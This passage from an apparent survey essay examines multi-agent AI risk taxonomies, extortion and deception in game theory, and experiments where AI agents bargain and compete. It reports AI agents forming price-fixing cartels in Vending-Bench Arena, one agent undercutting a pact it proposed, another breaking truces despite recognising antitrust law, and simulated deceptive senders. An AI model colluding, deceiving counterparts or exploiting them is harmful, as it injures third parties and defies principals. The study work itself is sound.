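- Multi-agent security: large numbers of connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

Several factors can contribute to the same failure. For example, one agent's private information might start a dispute, feedback between the agents might make it worse, and a lack of trust might keep them from settling it.

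### Where modelling other agents comes in

Hammond and colleagues do not include theory of mind among their seven factors. They mention it chiefly as a remedy for miscoordination when agents can communicate little or not at all. They suggest that agents built on the same underlying model may find each other easier to predict, though pairs of identical models often failed to match in Rocca and colleagues' word game.

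Similarity between agents might also prevent some conflicts. The case for defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma assumes that the other player's choice doesn't depend on yours. But an agent facing a near-copy of itself may treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Suppose the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability $p$. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3p$ and defecting has one of $p + 5(1-p) = 5-4p$, so cooperating is better once $p$ exceeds $5/7$, or about 71%. Some decision theorists accept this argument, while others object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

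Theory of mind can also help an agent deceive or threaten others. Hammond and colleagues trace deception to private information combined with diverging interests, and note that a gap in model size may make it easier for one model to deceive another. Planning a lie takes some idea of what the listener will believe, but an agent can mislead others without planning to. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program, trained only to make a profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders. That result alone is no evidence that the program represented anyone's beliefs.

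Threats depend more directly on what their targets believe. A commitment binds an agent in advance to a course of action, so that others must take it as given. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when others believe the agent will follow through. An agent that models its target's expectations well can therefore choose a threat the target will believe.

These different roles explain a prediction that Hammond and colleagues make in passing. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

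### Schemes based on scale and on experiments

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) sort risks by the number of agents involved. Micro-level risks arise among two to five agents and include a gradual shift in what shared terms mean, and instructions in one model's output that carry over into the next model's behaviour. At the meso level, among dozens or hundreds of agents, errors accumulate as agents reuse each other's work, and similar models agree too quickly on a wrong answer. The macro level covers whole systems and includes miscoordination, conflict escalation and collusion.

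Two of the macro entries involve modelling other agents. Conflict escalates as agents infer hostility in one another, and collusion can arise from agents' "mutual modeling of each other's responses". But two agents are enough to quarrel or fix a price, so group size is a poor way to classify these failures. The micro list includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which a single model can show in conversation with one person. This conflicts with Bisconti and colleagues' own definition of an emergent risk as one that tests of a single model cannot reveal. They call the taxonomy preliminary and report no experiments.

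In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulation for each of fifteen risks. Five involve agents pursuing their own incentives in ways that harm others. In two more, agents give too much weight to a majority or an authority, and in another five, a team fails to adapt, for instance by never asking about an unclear instruction. The last three are a mixed group. The risk closest to Nguyen's exploitation involves an agent that knows its counterpart's constraints and sets its offers to extract as much as possible.

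*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, takes a more practical approach and distinguishes cases by the rules the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may have agreed on a framework, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them. This distinction is more useful for identifying who can stop a failure than for explaining why it happens.

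The table matches entries from the first four schemes by what goes wrong. The matches are approximate, and "none" means a scheme has no direct entry.

| What goes wrong | Nguyen | Hammond and colleagues | Bisconti and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with one goal choose actions that don't fit together | None | Miscoordination | Coordination failure (meso) | Role allocation failure |
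| Agents with different goals waste gains they could have shared | None, unless it escalates | Conflict | Miscoordination (macro) | Competitive resource overreach; deadlock without an arbitrator |
| Each side answers the other with a costlier move | Catastrophic conflict escalation | Conflict, with destabilising dynamics | Conflict escalation (macro) | None |
| One agent profits from knowing more about the other | Exploitation | Information asymmetries; conflict if gains go to waste | None | Information asymmetry exploitation |
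| One agent gets another to follow harmful instructions | Exploitation | Multi-agent security | Prompt infection (micro) | None |
| Agents cooperate against a third party or their principals | Collective misalignment | Collusion | Collusion (macro); covert channels (micro) | Tacit collusion; steganography (hidden messages) |
| Errors grow as they pass between agents | None | Network effects | Cascading reliability loss (meso) | Semantic drift in handoffs |
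| A group settles on a wrong answer | None | Network effects, in part | False consensus (meso) | Majority sway; authority deference |

"Miscoordination" can mislead because papers use it differently. Bisconti and colleagues use it for agents that each do well by their own measure but together cause harm, as when everyone overfishes. Hammond and colleagues call that conflict, because the agents' goals differ. The distinction matters because better communication may solve a coordination problem between drivers, but it won't stop an agent from overfishing if the agent benefits from it.

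Nguyen's list omits miscoordination and cascading errors. This is understandable in a survey of what advanced theory of mind might make worse, since neither failure requires theory of mind and too little of it may even cause miscoordination. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the main multi-agent risks, alongside collusion, information leaks and harmful group behaviour that nobody designed.

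Cascading errors can occur without bad intentions or rivalry. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it factual questions about the original. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth version. Small errors in individual rewrites could add up to a decline of this size.

Taken literally, the term "collective misalignment" covers all of this, since the two drivers together produced a result that nobody wanted. However, Nguyen's examples are all of collusion. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) explains that people connect collusion with collective misalignment because sellers' agents can end up colluding while each faithfully pursues the goal it was given, so someone inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

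Exploitation only partly overlaps with conflict. If one agent takes a larger share and nothing is wasted, the outcome is still on the Pareto frontier, so it is not a conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. They nevertheless list extortion as an example of conflict, even though a threat that succeeds at once may waste nothing and so fall outside their definition.

### Two purchasing agents and ten valves

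*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) objects that a taxonomy can include collusion without identifying the interaction rules or information that produce it. Changing an invented case one fact at a time shows which facts each label depends on, though it can't show what real agents would do.

A supplier has ten valves left at $100 each. Two factories can use up to six each, and a valve is worth $300 to either factory, so a factory gains $200 on every valve it buys. Agent A buys for one factory and agent B for the other. The supplier takes one order from each agent, and if the orders add up to more than ten valves, it rejects both and sells the valves elsewhere.

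Suppose first that one company owns both factories and the agents can't communicate. The company gains $2,000 if the orders add up to ten, whether they split six and four or five and five. If each agent ignores the other and orders the six it can use, the supplier rejects both orders. If each expects the other to order six, both order four, and the company loses $400 because two valves go unsold. If each expects the other to reason that way and order four, both order six, and the supplier rejects both orders again. This is what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, and reasoning further ahead doesn't fix it if both agents reason equally far. The company can fix it with a standing instruction to order five, because it governs both agents.

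Now suppose the factories belong to different companies and the agents bargain by message. Both would gain from any split, but each would rather take six valves and leave the other four. Each holds out for six, the orders exceed ten, and both companies get nothing. Bargaining doesn't help because the problem is now conflict. Neither company can instruct the other's agent, so the remedy would have to be a rule that both accept.

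The dispute escalates if A pays a non-refundable deposit of $200 on six valves to prove that it won't settle for less. B could still take four and gain $800. But B thinks A will back down if B shows more resolve, so it puts a $300 deposit on six valves. Neither backs down, the supplier rejects both orders, and the companies lose their deposits. This exchange follows the pattern described by Nguyen's heading, but on a much smaller scale. Both deposits were meant to change what the other side expected, and B's failed because B misjudged A.

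Exploitation can be illustrated with the same example without the deposits. Suppose A works out from B's messages that B's factory will close without four valves. A insists on six of the ten valves, and B can't risk refusing. A's company gains $1,200 and B's gains $800, whereas each would have gained $1,000 from an even split. All ten valves are in use, so A has exploited B without causing a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Huang and colleagues' scheme has an entry for this kind of exploitation, but Bisconti and colleagues' scheme does not.

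A lie can make it both. Suppose B is under no such pressure, but A tells it that only six valves remain. B agrees to split them evenly and orders three, while A orders six. A's company again gains $1,200, but B's gains only $600 and one valve goes unsold. B could have had that valve at no cost to A, so the outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier. A has predicted B's action from B's false belief, as in the Sally-Anne test.

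Collusion becomes possible if the supplier replaces its fixed price with secret bids of at least $100 a valve and relies on the buyers to compete. Suppose that honest bidding would get each buyer five valves at $250 a valve, but the agents agree to bid $100 a valve for five each. Each company gains $1,000 instead of $250, and the supplier loses $1,500. The same agreement would have been the ideal way to settle the earlier dispute, but here it is collusion because it harms a supplier who was entitled to competition. It is also collective misalignment if the buyers told their agents to obey competition law, since the agents have then done something their principals didn't want, but not if the buyers are quietly pleased with the result.

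In the final case, both factories again have one owner, and the supplier has had ten boxes of ten valves all along. A third agent, which tracks stock, recorded "10 boxes" as "10 valves". A and B accept the figure and divide ten valves sensibly between them, and a planning agent shuts down a production line for lack of parts. This failure has nothing to do with goals or bargaining tactics, and no category in Nguyen's list covers it. Better theory of mind might still have helped a little, if A had asked how the stock agent came to believe there were only ten valves.

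## Exploitation and how a better model of the other makes it possible

Exploitation means gaining at another agent's expense by using a better model of it than it has of you. In the valve example, purchasing agent A worked out that B's factory would close without four valves, then exploited B by holding out for six.

B still did better than it would have done with no deal, so "at another's expense" has to be judged against a different baseline, which here is what B would have got from an agent that knew no more about B than B knew about it. The gain also has to come from A's model of B, so it wouldn't count as exploitation if A would have got six valves without knowing about the closure. The model doesn't have to include mental states. A program that notices its opponent's habit of playing rock and answers with paper is exploiting that opponent at order 0.

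### What exploitation is not

Suppose again that the seller's agent will accept anything above $60 and the buyer's agent will pay up to $100. If the seller has a firm offer of $90 from someone else, truthfully says so, and gets $91, it is bargaining hard. It takes most of the gain because it has a good alternative, and it would have got the same price with a poor model of the buyer. Now suppose the seller has no other offer, but infers from the buyer's hurried replies that the buyer must buy today and can go to $100. If the seller then asks for $99 and gets it, it is exploiting the buyer, even though the buyer still pays less than its limit, as in the first case.

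Superior skill can also leave the other side worse off. A seller that finds a cheaper shipper and undercuts a rival wins the sale without modelling the rival. A chess program can beat a person by calculating further ahead, assuming only that the person will play the best move available.

Exploitation and lying can occur separately. In the $99 sale, the seller exploited the buyer without lying. If the seller invents a rival bid of $95 but the buyer can see that nobody else is bidding, the seller has lied but gains nothing. The seller exploits the buyer with the invented bid when the seller correctly predicts that the buyer will believe it and the buyer doesn't see what the seller is doing.

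Exploitation differs from what game theorists call "exploitability", which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best possible reply to a fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock gives a best-replying opponent one point per round, while choosing at random gives it nothing on average. A strategy's exploitability is the same whoever the opponent is. Llama-2 barely exploited a partner that always made the same move, even though that partner was as exploitable as a player can be.

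The measure is a weaker guide to harm when interests partly agree. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* looks for best replies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the earlier table (5, 3, 1 and 0). An opponent can do well against both a player who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat, but only the first is harmed. The best reply to constant cooperation leaves the cooperator with nothing, while the best reply to tit-for-tat in a long game gives both sides 3 points a round.

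### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that simple rules can let one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma force an unfair split on the other, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player following such a rule cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round.

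In this example, the extortioner's surplus is always three times its partner's. A player's surplus is its average score minus 1, the score each player gets when both defect. The second column below gives the extortioner's rule, which is its probability of cooperating in the next round. The third gives the expected change in its cooperation, which is that probability, minus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. The last column gives the extortioner's surplus in that round minus three times its partner's.

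| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Expected change in its cooperation | Its surplus minus three times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is exactly 26 times the third. Added up over a whole game, the changes in the third column come to the difference between the extortioner's last move and its first, which is never more than 1 in either direction. Their average per round therefore shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The last column must then average zero too, so if $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score and $s_Y$ is the partner's,

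$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

This argument holds however the partner plays. Press and Dyson's own proof uses a determinant that equals zero, which is why such rules are called "zero-determinant strategies".

The rule fixes the ratio between the two surpluses but leaves their size to the partner. If the partner always cooperates, the only outcomes are mutual cooperation and a defection by the extortioner alone. Let $c$ be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run,

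$$c = \tfrac{11}{13}\,c + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c), \quad\text{so}\quad c = \tfrac{7}{11}$$

$$s_X = 3\cdot\tfrac{7}{11} + 5\cdot\tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{41}{11} \approx 3.73, \qquad s_Y = 3\cdot\tfrac{7}{11} + 0\cdot\tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{21}{11} \approx 1.91$$

The same calculation works for a partner that cooperates at random in some fixed share of rounds.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's score per round | Partner's score per round |
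|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will move down this table, because each increase in cooperation raises its score a little. It ends up cooperating in every round and scoring 1.91 points, when mutual cooperation would have given it 3. Press and Dyson call such a partner an "evolutionary player", and its best response is to give in. Once it cooperates fully, the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, since no mix of outcomes would give either player more without giving the other less. Extortion that fully succeeds therefore exploits the partner without producing conflict.

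Press and Dyson conclude that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better. Such a player can ask why the extortioner behaves this way and whether it would stop. If the player switches from always cooperating to always defecting, it loses 0.91 points a round, but the extortioner loses 2.73. This makes the game an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

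Suppose refusal eventually persuades the extortioner to cooperate in every round, and the partner then does the same. The partner then gets 3 points a round instead of 1.91. Ignoring the few rounds it takes to change over, the partner scores more overall by refusing than by giving in if the extortioner yields before 6/11 (about 55%) of the remaining rounds have passed. With 100 rounds left, the partner can refuse for up to 54 of them and still come out ahead. Until the extortioner yields, refusal leaves both players worse off, so it turns exploitation into conflict in the wide sense.

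Refusing also fails completely if the extortioner isn't paying attention. According to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, Dyson described the winning strategy as "go to lunch". A player who has fixed the four probabilities and stopped watching can't learn from being refused, so a partner who knows this has no reason to refuse.

This raises a difficulty for the definition of exploitation, because the extortioner's rule contains no model of the partner. The rule guarantees the extortioner three times the partner's surplus, which is nothing if the partner's surplus is zero. A player has good reason to choose the rule only if it expects the partner to give in, so the player, or whoever programmed it, uses the better model when choosing the rule. Someone who chose those four probabilities at random and happened to meet a compliant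 partner would score the same points without exploiting anyone in the sense used here.

### Why extortioners do badly in company

Press and Dyson's paper attracted a lot of attention, and Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained of hype and misinterpretation. A strategy can outscore its opponents without earning much, which is easy to miss. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin replied to Press and Dyson that generous strategies do better in evolving populations, where strategies that earn more become more common.

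A generous strategy uses the same mathematics in reverse. In this example, a generous player takes the extortioner's place in the first table and cooperates with probability 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after the four outcomes. Its shortfall from 3 points is always twice the other player's, so it bears most of the loss when cooperation breaks down. Combining the two rules gives the long-run scores for every pairing.

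| Score per round | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Generous player | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The extortioner wins its match with the generous player by 2.2 to 1.4. But against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so in a population of these two types, the share of generous players grows from any starting mix. Extortioners do worst against each other because each demands three times the other's surplus, which is only possible if both surpluses are zero.

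An extortioner could avoid this by recognising other extortioners and treating them differently. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) predicts that this advantage would not last, because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. Recognition can also support cooperation. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers what others are like from their behaviour and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. As a result, cooperation emerged in their simulated populations.

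People sometimes refuse extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous co-players. Participants facing extortioners withheld some cooperation, which lowered their own scores but lowered the extortioners' scores more.

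*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for long games in which participants knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The difference makes sense if people refuse to give in to extortion to teach the other player a lesson, since there is little point in teaching a program that follows a fixed rule. But the longer games also gave participants more time to discover that they earned more by cooperating, so knowing that the opponent was a computer may not explain the whole difference.

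### Negotiating at different orders

The extortioner needs only the crude prediction that its partner will choose its most rewarding option. A detailed model is more useful in negotiation, where an agent has to find an offer that the other side will prefer to its alternatives. de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, measured how much each order of theory of mind helps an agent in the board game Colored Trails.

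Three simulated players start at the centre of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles, each with a goal tile and four coloured chips. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of that colour. A player earns 50 points for reaching its goal and 5 for each unused chip, and loses 10 for each step it falls short. Two rival players each offer to swap chips with the third, the responder, without seeing each other's offers. The responder accepts whichever offer is better for it, or neither. The rivals used theory of mind of order 0 to 4 and played 1,000 practice games before the one that counted.

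When the board and goals stayed the same, an order-0 agent could learn from experience which offers the responder accepted. Against an order-0 rival, an order-0 agent gained about 15 points from negotiating and an order-1 agent gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed every game, experience was almost useless, so the order-0 agent never learned what to offer, kept asking for all the chips, and gained nothing. An order-1 agent gained 22 points against an order-0 rival in these games because it could work out from any board what the responder needed.

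Second- and third-order theory of mind each brought further gains in all the environments, although on the fixed board they helped only against a rival that also used theory of mind. Fourth-order theory of mind brought no gain over third-order.

Much of the benefit went to the responder, who used no theory of mind. On the fixed board, the responder gained 21.4 points when both rivals were of order 0 and 28.1 when both were of order 2, while the rivals' gains fell from 15.0 to 14.4 each. Two good modellers competing for the same responder had to offer it more. Their generosity was strategic, since an order-2 agent improved its offer only if it thought its rival might do so too. By contrast, order 3 helped only the agent using it.

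In an influential summary of this experiment, Street writes that agents score successively higher up to an "order of intentionality" of five. That count includes the reasoner's own thought, so five corresponds to order 4 here, and Street overstates the range by one order. The results do support Street's example, that "I think that you think that I think" beats "I think that you think", which compares order 2 with order 1.

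Street also cites earlier simulations by the same researchers as evidence that higher orders of theory of mind give a competitive advantage in negotiation. In those simulations, two agents took turns making offers, and neither knew the other's goal. But de Weerd and colleagues now say that increasingly higher orders did not bring higher scores in that setting. An order-1 agent prevented talks from collapsing, but its order-0 partner took the larger share. The order-0 agent did best when it learned nothing from rejection and repeated its demand. The order-1 agent gave way because it could see that a small share was better than none, which is much the same reason that an evolutionary player gives in to an extortioner.

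In those talks, an order-2 agent usually got more than an order-1 partner, and two order-2 agents divided the gains fairly evenly. The order-2 agent had an advantage because it could choose offers to influence what its partner believed. It might reveal its goal so that the partner could propose a useful trade, or hide the goal and exaggerate the value of its own chips, whichever it expected to gain more from.

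### Feeding false evidence to a shallower agent

An order-1 agent infers what others want from what they do. An order-2 agent knows this and can act so that the order-1 agent draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a buyer might feign interest in an item it doesn't want so that the seller asks less for the one it does want.

*$\aleph$-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of deception in a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers some of it to a receiver, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The paper numbers levels of reasoning from −1, so its levels 0 and 1 are orders 1 and 2 here.

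The order-1 receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. Two of them want to keep a minimum share, of 0.1 or 0.5, and open with offers close to zero. They raise their offers after a rejection, so the receiver should reject low offers until they stop improving. The third sender picks every offer at random, regardless of rejections, so the receiver should accept any offer it makes.

The actual sender reasons at order 2 and pretends to be the random one. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two threshold senders would hardly ever make. Suppose the receiver starts out thinking all three types equally likely and gives each threshold sender a 1% chance of opening with 0.5. A random sender makes that offer one time in 11, so the receiver is now

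$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 82\%$$

sure that it faces a random sender. The real sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver goes on accepting them. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as anything else, so no single low offer counts against that explanation. In the simulations, the receiver went on believing it for all twelve rounds. The sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if it had the lower minimum, and 70% more if it had the higher one.

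If the sender followed its first offer with eleven offers of 0.1, an outside observer could easily see that the receiver was wrong to think it random, because a truly random sender would make eleven identical offers in a row only about once in 26 billion games. But the receiver only compares the explanations on its list with each other, and doesn't check whether the best one explains the offers well. It also can't add the true explanation to the list, because an agent in this framework can attribute to others only lower orders of theory of mind than its own, as in the logic of Top and colleagues. To represent a sender that models it completely, the receiver would have to model its own reasoning from outside, which Alon and colleagues say no recursive framework of this kind allows.

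### Noticing deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that lets the receiver notice that something is wrong without working out what it is. It adds two checks on every type of sender in the receiver's model.

One check tests whether the pattern of offers is typical of that type. The receiver simulates many games against the type, then uses gzip, a file-compression program, to compress both the real sequence of offers and each simulated one. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a real sequence that compresses much better than the simulated ones is suspicious. The other check compares the receiver's total winnings with its winnings in the simulations. If a type fails either check in any round, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

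If no type is left, the receiver concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops using its beliefs to choose its moves. In a zero-sum game, it then plays to limit the worst that any opponent could do to it. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, which leaves both sides worse off. This refusal works as a deterrent because the sender can simulate the receiver and predict it. The receiver does the same as Press and Dyson's player with a theory of mind, but doesn't need to understand its opponent.

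The sender still pretended to be random, but now it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total near what a random sender would have given. With one combination of settings for the two checks, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With most settings, the sender with the higher minimum didn't engage, because the offers it would have needed to make weren't worthwhile.

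A smaller gap can still leave the receiver worse off. Some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with no defence, because the game ended early and both sides missed the remaining rounds. Strict settings also raised false alarms against a sender that really was random, so the receiver turned down money even though nobody was trying to cheat it. No single setting was best against every sender, and a receiver that knew which sender it faced wouldn't need the defence.

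A capable deceiver can also adapt to the checks by simulating them and taking as much as it can without setting them off. The defence therefore limits how much a deceiver can take but does not stop the deception.

Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar check to the output of language models, but they tested only small simulated agents whose models of the simple senders were exactly right. An agent that had merely misjudged how an honest partner behaves would detect the same kind of mismatch and might break off a good deal. The check on winnings also reacts when the receiver earns more than it expected, so an unusually generous partner could set it off. Alon and colleagues note that designers could tune it to respond only to losses, but that a deceiver might be generous at first to betray the receiver at the end.

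## Experiments in which AI agents take advantage of one another

Alon and colleagues designed their sender to deceive, but it is an open question whether language model agents will take advantage of one another at all. In an early test in 2023, Mukobi and colleagues found some language models highly exploitable in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

Later experiments use markets, simulated businesses and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They can usually measure whether one agent gained by making another worse off. It's much harder to tell whether the agent gained because it understood the other better, since a stronger AI model also tends to be better at arithmetic, planning and keeping track of a long task.

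### A market with stronger and weaker agents

The clearest price data come from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting that person again.

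Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One all-Opus market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged real goods based on those deals. They didn't learn which market counted until they had filled in a survey. The mixed markets were run only to compare the two models.

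| What Anthropic compared | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person in the mixed markets | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price of the same item when Opus sells | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when Opus buys | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

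The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The last two rows use all 782 deals from the four markets. The average price was $20.05, so a person with the weaker agent lost 12% or 13% on each deal. The average person in the real market sold 2.7 things and bought 2.7. At that rate, the two gaps would add up to about $14 per person.

Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the last row, so over half of it probably comes from differences in which items were sold.

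The people on the losing side did not appear to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. They also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because in a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Still, any effect was small enough to miss, even with the results side by side.

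Opus gained at the other side's expense, because a higher price for the seller is a loss to the buyer. It is much less clear whether it did so by modelling the other side. In Anthropic's own example of a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. The asking prices, set before any buyer had replied, account for $20 of the $30 difference. Opus may have just had a better idea of what a ruby is worth.

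Another example is a broken folding bike, which Haiku sold for $38 and Opus sold to the same person for $65. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent said in its first message that it had up to $100 for the right bike. Opus does not seem to have exploited this information. It asked for $75, was offered $55, and suggested splitting the difference.

A tougher bargaining style doesn't seem to explain the results either. Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Once Anthropic accounted for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, these instructions had no significant effect on what anyone sold, earned or paid. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how their agents performed. For now, general ability explains the results of Project Deal at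 least as well as theory of mind does.

### Price pacts between vending machines

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena have more time to learn about each other. The startup Andon Labs gives each one $500 and a vending machine at the same location, and ranks them by how much money they have after a simulated year. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms for them, so they couldn't look up which model they were facing.

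Sellers who share a location have a reason to fix prices, and Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to do so in an early round. The results of three later rounds differed widely. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the June games, and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the September games. TechFeed reports the July balances.

| Arena round, 2026 | Result | Price pacts |
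|---|---|---|
| June, 5 games | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 initiated all of them; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400; Claude Opus 5 about $7,000; Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined pacts in all six of its games |
| September, 4 games | GPT-6 Sol first by about $2,400; Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 almost level behind it | None |

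One pact from July comes close to exploitation as defined above. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

As an invented example, suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. Under the pact, each seller makes 65 cents on 30 bottles, or $19.50 a day. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent and charges $2.14, it makes 64 cents on all 90 bottles, or $57.60, and the other two make nothing. Sol makes $38.10 more than under the pact each day until the others notice. If they notice after the first day and a price war drives everyone down to $1.55, each seller makes $1.50 a day, which is $18 less than under the pact. That loss cancels Sol's gain in a little over two days, unless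 the pact was about to collapse anyway.

To plan this from the start, Sol would have to predict what its rivals expect it to charge, which takes second-order theory of mind. However, a program that always charges a cent less than its cheapest rival would also have charged $2.14, with no plan to deceive anybody. The timing suggests that Sol planned the deception, but only its reasoning from before it made the proposal could show whether it did.

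Breaking agreements was not a reliable way to win. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, but finished behind Sol. Opus 5 also proposed price floors after recognising that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

Fable 5 did even worse from its pacts in June, when it proposed all of them and came last. It had also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan was meant to gain from a rival, but it took little insight into the rival's mind, because Fable 5 only had to predict that the rival would accept a convenient source of stock.

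More capable models are not consistently more willing to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels with Opus 4.8 than with earlier models. Opus 5 then took part in cartels in every game, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Some of the difference between models comes from how much they email other agents in general. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but after Andon Labs adjusted for this, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

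### Whether the Arena rewards outwitting rivals

In a separate test called Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs has each model run a machine alone for a year, dealing with suppliers and customers but no competitors. If a model won in the Arena mainly by outwitting its rivals, its lead should be larger there than in Vending-Bench 2.

| Model, September 2026 | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Arena balance as a share of the balance alone |
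|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

GPT-6 Sol led the runner-up by $3,891 when the models ran alone, but by only $2,436 in the Arena. It won three of the four Arena games, but seems to have done so by running its vending machine well. Opus 5.5, the model that kept turning down price pacts, lost the least from having competitors. This comparison is crude because machines at one location share customers, which may shrink the differences between all three models.

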